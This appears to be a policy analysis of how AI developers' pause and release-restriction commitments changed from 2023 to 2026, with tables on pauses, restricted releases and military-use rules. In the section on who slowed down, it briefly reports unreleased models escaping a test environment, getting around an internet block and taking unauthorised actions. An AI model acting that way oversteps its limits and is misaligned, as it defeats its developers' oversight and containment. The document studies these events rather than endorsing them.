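In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise did not depend on what other developers did, except in extreme emergencies.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Anthropic never announced a pause under the promise in the 29 months before withdrawing it.

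OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic's promise. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it could continue developing a model only if safeguards kept the remaining risk below "Critical", the highest level. Under the 2025 version, it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This commitment was about as firm as Anthropic's, but it covered only the most dangerous models rather than every safety level.

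Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was more flexible. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could either pause development or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But because of the threshold's "uniquely enable" test, a model no more dangerous than a rival's might never reach it.

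### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In it, the company gives the same reason it gives for its security standards, which is that if it held back alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research, and that the world could end up less safe than if it had kept going.

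Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member favored flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

A long pause would make Anthropic fall behind the frontier. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, rivals' models could complete tasks about ten times as long at the end of a year-long pause as at its start. A pause of a few weeks would set Anthropic back far less, and researchers could keep studying the models they already had. The risk of falling behind is therefore a much stronger argument against an open-ended pause than against a short one.

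It also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the whole commitment. The 2024 exception already let the company lower its safeguards if a reckless rival got ahead, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic previously had to pause unless that exception applied, but under version 3.0 it has to pause only if its rivals are well behind or demonstrably careful.

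The rewrite turned strict security and other precautions from promises into advice to the industry. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that malicious insiders with full access, even the chief executive, would get no significant help from it in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. This work is useful, but Anthropic could do all of it and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. Anthropic now sets out its concrete plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it describes the goals there as "not hard commitments".

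### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They appear in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, and the table summarises their wording.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
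| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

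A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a steep requirement because if models normally improved ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold instead.

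Anthropic has trouble telling whether its own models have crossed this line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July 2026, although METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line. A rival would have to guess without the extensive non-public data that METR had.

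To know that it is in the lead, Anthropic would have to make such a guess about every competitor. Suppose it has five serious competitors and is 90% sure, independently for each one, that the competitor won't soon have a highly capable model. The chance that none of the five will soon have one is only 59%. To be 95% sure about all five, Anthropic would have to be about 99% sure about each.

The commitment to delay is also easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but the duty ends as soon as it stops believing that the lead is significant. A persuasive rumour about a rival's unreleased model could therefore end the duty.

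To confirm the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic would need to see their safety work as well as their research. A single secretive company could prevent the scenario from applying. If four developers with highly capable models proved that they had contained the risk and a fifth refused to show anything, Anthropic would not have to match the four. Embedded evaluators could supply the missing evidence, but only if every relevant developer let them in.

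General upleveling is the easiest scenario to recognise, at least for precautions that rivals publish, but it never requires a delay.

None of the policy's scenarios requires a delay when several developers are close to a highly capable model and at least one can't show that it has contained the risk. This may be the most dangerous case, and it is probably the one that most resembles the present. The policy has stated since April 2026 that Anthropic may consider pausing even when no scenario applies, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

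### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competitor clauses

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

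It should be easier to tell when OpenAI's clause applies than when Anthropic's Appendix A does, because a release is public and outsiders can test the released model. OpenAI's safeguards should also stay in place if it isn't sure that a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it isn't sure that one of its scenarios applies.

OpenAI's clause still gives the company a lot of discretion. Safeguards only slightly better than a reckless rival's would count as more protective, but perhaps not by enough to matter. OpenAI itself also judges whether it has met the conditions. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it is vague about how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

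Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three because the proviso about other companies in its 2025 framework covers all its precautions, not only security. OpenAI can lower a requirement only after another developer's reckless release, while Google DeepMind could justify doing so because a rival had failed to act.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic or opposed stricter laws because of the pause commitment can't easily undo that choice.

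Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to treat the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a real commitment to pause. In October 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

Anthropic replies that it always intended to revise the policy over time. From the start, the policy included a procedure for changing it, so readers had no good reason to think it was permanent.

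GovAI points out that Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a requirement to explain in its new risk reports why it is continuing development. This lets Anthropic say that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to go ahead. Judging by Karnofsky's complaint about the old policy, the change might help because staff have less reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability if finding one no longer forces the company to stop.

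The critics are right about the promise, though the new policy may well produce more honest reports. The promise was meant to restrain Anthropic when restraint would put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason for withdrawing it. Recruits and legislators now have good reason to discount similar promises, including those from other companies.

### The threshold Anthropic declared met in November

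On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner reports that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

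Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause development. Its policy instead requires it to carry out its planned security projects and logging, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. Its staff must become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic must also report on this work and have at least one independent party review the reports.

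Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated attack system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

The 2025 version of the policy would have been much stricter. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic had to pause training until it met at least its ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to stop theft by states. Its current security goal is less ambitious, so under the old policy it would probably have had to pause, invoke the 2024 exception or change the rule. The comparison is imperfect because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November declaration is based on a forecast.

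The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's view of incentives. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold before any of its models had clearly done so, which would have been much harder if the announcement had required it to stop work. But companies selling shares have a legal duty to disclose important risks, so Anthropic might have been just as frank in the prospectus under the old policy. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

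It is also unclear whether the declaration triggers Appendix A. If Anthropic expects a highly capable model imminently, it meets the first half of the condition for being "in the lead", and a duty to delay would depend on what it knows about its competitors. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

### The calls for a slower pace

After giving up on pausing alone, Anthropic began to argue for a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was genuine and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

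In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement on pacing the frontier. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his reasons was how quickly AI had advanced since the summer. He proposed that companies bring in embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

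Altman's pledge of 12 September matched the proposal on evaluators, the least demanding of the three and the only one that a company can carry out alone. Slowing development is at best an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. Public statements can build some of that confidence, but companies give up very little by making them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also published an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Regulators could enforce the limits on speed that Amodei wants partly by checking dates, but a limit on intelligence would first require developers to agree on how to measure it.

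In his essay of 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race as well as to be careful. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

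### Who has slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training since the summer of 2026.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
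| By September | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | 11 days | A model got around a block on internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Safeguards not yet ready |

OpenAI's August pause is the nearest thing on record to a developer keeping a conditional commitment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the level at which the company's framework called for a halt. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time.

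But the halt was only partial, and the framework may not have caused it. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that smaller training runs continued. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), the company also moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, so it had a practical reason to stop regardless of what its framework required.

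*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that same month, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. If that figure applies to a large part of OpenAI's research, the monitoring will cost more over a year than a two-week pause.

OpenAI's September pause in training ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this three weeks later, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and blocked internet access before resuming. This looks like an ordinary pause for repairs, which any company might make after finding its models could reach systems they were supposed to stay out of.

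Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as a repair because no incident prompted it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company moved the training run from November to January because its safety and security measures were not ready, and that it will wait longer if they still aren't. This is very close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February, but Anthropic now decides for itself when to pause and when the safeguards are good enough, with no published standard that would require it to pause.

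Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

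The voluntary version slows research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would let them work 25% faster, waiting 14 days to use it would set them back by less than three days, and waiting 90 days would set them back by 18. If a developer produced a new frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers permanently one model behind. But the waiting period would restrain a developer more as its models took over more of the research, which is when limiting the speed of development would matter most.

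These sacrifices are real but small, and none depended on a rival's agreement. Altman and Brockman published their essay the same day as Anthropic's announcement and did not match it with a delay of their own.

### Obstacles to slowing down together

Companies that agree to pause together may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

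A developer can still slow down on its own and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November. Competitors can also jointly ask Congress for a law. Even public appeals to rivals carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that merely invited a rival to collude, usually over prices. A pause that a government ordered or supervised would be much safer legally, which gives Amodei one practical reason to want governments involved.

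American companies could all slow down and still lose ground to Chinese developers outside the agreement. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a weaker objection to short pauses than to long ones. If Chinese developers were six months behind, a complete halt of six weeks would use up about a quarter of the lead, and a year's halt would erase it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also welcomes the hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country trains its models.

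The White House has so far focused on how companies oversee their models, and the companies that signed its September accord did not agree to train more slowly. Amodei wants any federal law on the pace of development to set a minimum that states can exceed. Some in Washington want federal law to override state rules, which could also prevent states from limiting the pace of development. Lotz notes that pressure for new restrictions is growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

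Even a legal agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic acknowledged in its proposal for a global mechanism that the leading developers would have to prove they had slowed. Inspectors under the nuclear missile treaties could count missiles at known sites, but a developer uses the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Suppose a developer stops a training run that occupied 40% of its chips and moves those chips to smaller experiments. An inspector who checks only the large run will report a pause, although the company is using as much computing power as before.

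Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that would make such a switch easier to spot: how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI matters because a developer could speed up even if its computing power stayed the same. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need figures from every developer, measured the same way. METR is well placed to start comparing them because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, although its work at OpenAI is still narrow.

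## Holding capable models back from general release

A developer that has finished training a dangerous model can still limit who uses it. Limiting access usually costs the developer less than pausing training, because it keeps the model and can sell it later.

| Restriction | How it works | What it protects against | What it misses outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer releases weaker versions first, or widens access in steps | Misuse that nobody foresaw, since the developer can stop at an early stage | Dangers that appear only at the last stage |
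| Selected users only | The developer vets each customer | Misuse by strangers | A dishonest customer, or a hacker who takes over a customer's account |
| Weaker public version | Filters block dangerous requests or pass them to a less capable model | Misuse in the subjects the filters cover | Jailbreaks, and dangers for which nobody built a filter |
| No outside release | Only the developer's staff use the model | All misuse by outsiders, unless they steal the weights | Defenders can't use the model either |

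None of these restrictions covers the risk from using a model inside the company. While a model is withheld, the developer's staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in summer 2026 was unreleased, as Heath reported. The Claude model that took unauthorised actions in one of the July incidents was Mythos 5, according to Nolan, and only vetted organisations could buy it. Withholding a model can increase the internal risk if the company uses the spare computing power to run more copies for its own research.

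OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fluent text. Because it worried about fake news and spam, the company published only a small version in February. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy. The harm OpenAI feared never clearly appeared, so GPT-2 is a poor test of whether staged release works.

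### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model without a commercial release, and announced no plans for one.

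The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations got access. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were launch partners too, so some companies that build competing models had access despite the restriction.

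Anthropic filtered these partners' exchanges with the model less strictly than it filters the public's. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third party's summary of the system card, Anthropic used probes to monitor the exchanges for misuse but not to block them. Someone who hacked a partner's account could therefore have obtained dangerous answers before Anthropic intervened.

By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Giving more organisations access helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to try. As an illustration, if each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, the yearly chance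 of at least one intrusion would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Vetting therefore has to get stricter as organisations are added to keep the overall risk from rising.

Anthropic also said on 2 June that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. These are hard to build because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the sender wants to repair the program or attack it.

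A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards prevent everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted.

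The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for less precise ones. Fable 5 sends some requests to a weaker model, which is safer when a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker but gives some honest users worse answers. Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later versions. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

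OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers who have verified their identity use its models with fewer refusals. It started in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, although it had started vetting users first. Google was a Glasswing partner, and participants could use Mythos Preview through its cloud service, among others.

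### Restrictions that came from the government

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

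Neither restriction is evidence that restraint spreads through competition. Anthropic had decided to sell Fable 5 and stopped only when ordered to. OpenAI agreed to a request that was formally voluntary, but the government could have used the same export controls against it.

It is also hard to tell whether some of Anthropic's restrictions were its own choice. Anthropic worked closely with the US government for several weeks before expanding Glasswing, and it deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. Outsiders don't know what officials asked for in those talks. The April restriction is the clearest case of a developer's own choice, because no government is known to have ordered it.

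An executive order from June 2026 gave the government a role in ordinary releases as well. It calls for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any licensing requirement. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* reports that the government would get access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to trusted partners. Officials would also oversee the choice of those partners, so even a restricted release would involve the government.

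By August, releases of frontier models had slowed. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race behind a safety car. The developers had no formal agreement to slow down, but Siegler thought the White House's plan to vet models before wide release could have much the same effect. With such a plan in place, it is hard to tell whether a late release reflects a developer's own caution unless the developer explains the delay.

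### The release pause of November 2026

Amodei gave an explanation on 30 November. His essay announcing the training delay also describes a pause in releases, and some news reports conflated the two. Anthropic has taken four separate measures.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve, with no date |
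| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | During further testing and work on monitoring, length not given |
| Training delay | Pretraining (initial training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research on later ones | 14 days |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on releases but treats six weeks as the length of the release pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause holds back models that are finished or nearly finished, while the training delay affects a model that barely exists yet.

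The pause covers only "general release", so Anthropic can still give a new model to vetted organisations. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models stay on sale. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name a model and says only that the pause was recent. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and outsiders can't tell whether the pause began after that launch or had delayed it.

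Amodei's reason is that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had already built filters that need very little compute, but such filters may still miss too many harmful requests. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, and a new model makes each missed request ten times as damaging. The filter would then have to miss only one in 10,000 to keep the expected harm the same.

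The condition for ending the pause doesn't mention competitors, so Anthropic can't end it just because a rival releases something. But as with the training delay, Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A promise to wait for a published score from an outside tester would be easier to check and easier for other developers to copy.

The limit on internal use is more unusual than the release pause. Anthropic restricted its own staff's use while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, which addresses a risk from internal use that restricted releases do not address.

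No rival had publicly matched the release pause by 5 December. Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day that Amodei published his. In it, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

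Anthropic wasn't the first to slow its launches, though. In August OpenAI said it was slowing both the development and release of new models (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Five days is also very little time for a rival to change its release schedule, although it can make a statement sooner. On 12 September the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

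### What withholding cost Anthropic

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures in that passage. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders can at least estimate part of what Anthropic gave up by holding Mythos Preview back from general release.

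Glasswing participants pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic therefore earns the same revenue from Glasswing with 40% as much use, and its partners include some of the largest companies in the world. Many partners probably paid little at first because Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which is less than 1% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

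Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows no obvious sign that withholding Mythos Preview did serious commercial damage. General customers could use a Mythos-class model for only about three days of the second quarter, between the launch of Fable 5 and the government's order, yet revenue rose from about $4.4 billion to $11.6 billion. It rose by less in the third quarter, to $17 billion, with Fable on sale throughout. However, price cuts held back the third-quarter figure, and revenue might have grown even faster in the spring if everyone could have bought Mythos Preview.

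Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to sell the model to everyone anyway. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Rijo's report on its results. If it was already short of capacity in the spring, serving Mythos customers would have taken chips away from other sales, so delaying general release would have cost it little.

Restricting access also attracted attention. Amodei has written that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that policymakers have become more open to acting on AI. When a company says its model is too dangerous to sell, it also tells customers how capable its next product will be.

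Investors don't seem to have minded the November announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the share offering, that is about $105 billion, roughly fifty times the upper estimate of what a one-month delay would cost in a quarter. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend and the announcement implied that Anthropic had stronger unreleased models.

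Anthropic also stood to gain more goodwill than usual. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

When a developer holds a model back from general release, the largest benefit it keeps is probably in research, because staff can still use the model. Each week of limits on internal use may therefore set Anthropic back more than a week of delayed sales.

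In the formula for a developer's decision, giving a model only to selected users is highly visible (v close to 1), brings a large reward (r) and loses less business (k) than withholding it altogether. It may therefore be worth doing even if no rival follows. That would explain why both Anthropic and OpenAI do it, and it weakens the case for counting restricted release among the costly practices that competition can't spread. Withholding a model from everyone for many months would be a much harder test, because no customers would be paying for it.

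### How long a capability stays scarce

Withholding a capability prevents misuse only until someone else offers the same thing. Earlier cases suggest this can take from a few months to a year and a half.

| Capability | Held back from | Available elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent passages of text (OpenAI's GPT-2) | February 2019 | August 2019, the students' copy | 6 months |
| Open-ended conversation (Google's LaMDA) | May 2021 | November 2022, ChatGPT | 18 months |
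| Realistic images from a description (OpenAI's DALL-E 2) | April 2022 | August 2022, Stable Diffusion, with open weights | Over 4 months |
| Advanced hacking (Claude Mythos Preview) | April 2026 | Inside OpenAI by about September 2026 | About 5 months, though not as a public offer |

Google's LaMDA is the clearest case in which withholding a model hurt the company that built it. Google held the chatbot back partly because of concerns about safety and accuracy, and OpenAI became the market leader with ChatGPT. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public four months after ChatGPT's release.

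The date for Mythos Preview is the least certain in the table because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company placed at its Critical level for hacking, was at least about as capable. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. On that trend, other models would catch up around November. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

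Nobody has shown that an open-weight model has caught up with the models being held back. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks had risen markedly since September from people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the centre considered the attacks faster and cheaper but not novel. The attackers may just have been using weaker models more often.

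The value of a head start also depends on how quickly defenders use it. Anthropic says Mythos-class models find flaws so quickly that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing them. If defenders needed nine months to fix the serious flaws and a rival released an unfiltered model after six, attackers would have three months to exploit whatever was left, even if Anthropic still withheld its own model.

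Johnson reports that Amodei wants legislation that would let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. Such a law could hold back every American developer's most dangerous models at once, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

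## How restrictions are loosened one company after another

When one developer drops a restriction, rivals that keep theirs may lose customers to it. Rivals that later drop the restriction may also draw less criticism, because journalists and employees have seen another company do the same. One company's decision could therefore lead others to follow, even if all of them would have preferred that every company keep the restriction.

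The formula for a developer's decision gives an idea of how far such a chain might run. A developer keeps a restriction as long as the benefits (v·r + a − c) exceed the business it loses to rivals that lack the restriction, (1 − q)·k. Suppose five developers share a restriction, k is 40 for each, and one drops it for reasons of its own. The other four value the restriction at 5, 15, 25 and 45. Each now loses 10 in business by keeping it, so the developer that values it at 5 drops it too. The loss then rises to 20, and the developer at 15 drops the restriction. At a loss of 30, the developer at 25 does the same. The last developer loses 40 but values the restriction at 45, so it keeps it.

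The last developer could also drop the restriction if fewer people objected each time a company did so. If each change lowered the restriction's value to that developer by 2, four changes would lower it from 45 to 37.

A list of dates can't prove that companies loosened a restriction because their rivals did. The evidence would be stronger if the later companies competed with the earlier ones for the same customers, acted soon after a rival won business by loosening the restriction first, and gave rivals' behaviour as a reason. Other explanations would also have to be unlikely, such as a demand from a shared customer, a change of government or new evidence that the restriction was unnecessary.

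### Rules on military use, 2024 to 2026

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change and kept only a ban on developing or using weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to make the rules clearer and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety.

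Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models also excluded military use. In November 2024, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. Gizmodo described this as a shift away from the company's policy. The announcement came days after reports that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies the same week, through the data company Palantir.

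In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*). It dropped the promise in February 2025, weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

| Date | Developer | Change | Reason the company gave |
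|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its ban on "military and warfare" | Clearer rules, and some national security work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Beneficial uses by carefully chosen agencies |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens Llama to American defence agencies | American leadership in AI and global security |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
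| September 2025 | Meta | Extends access to Llama to American allies | American and allied leadership in AI |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Accepts "all lawful purposes" on classified networks, with some limits | The military needs strong models, and relations with AI companies needed calming |
| May 2026 | Eight companies | Accept "any lawful use" on classified networks | Varied or not stated |

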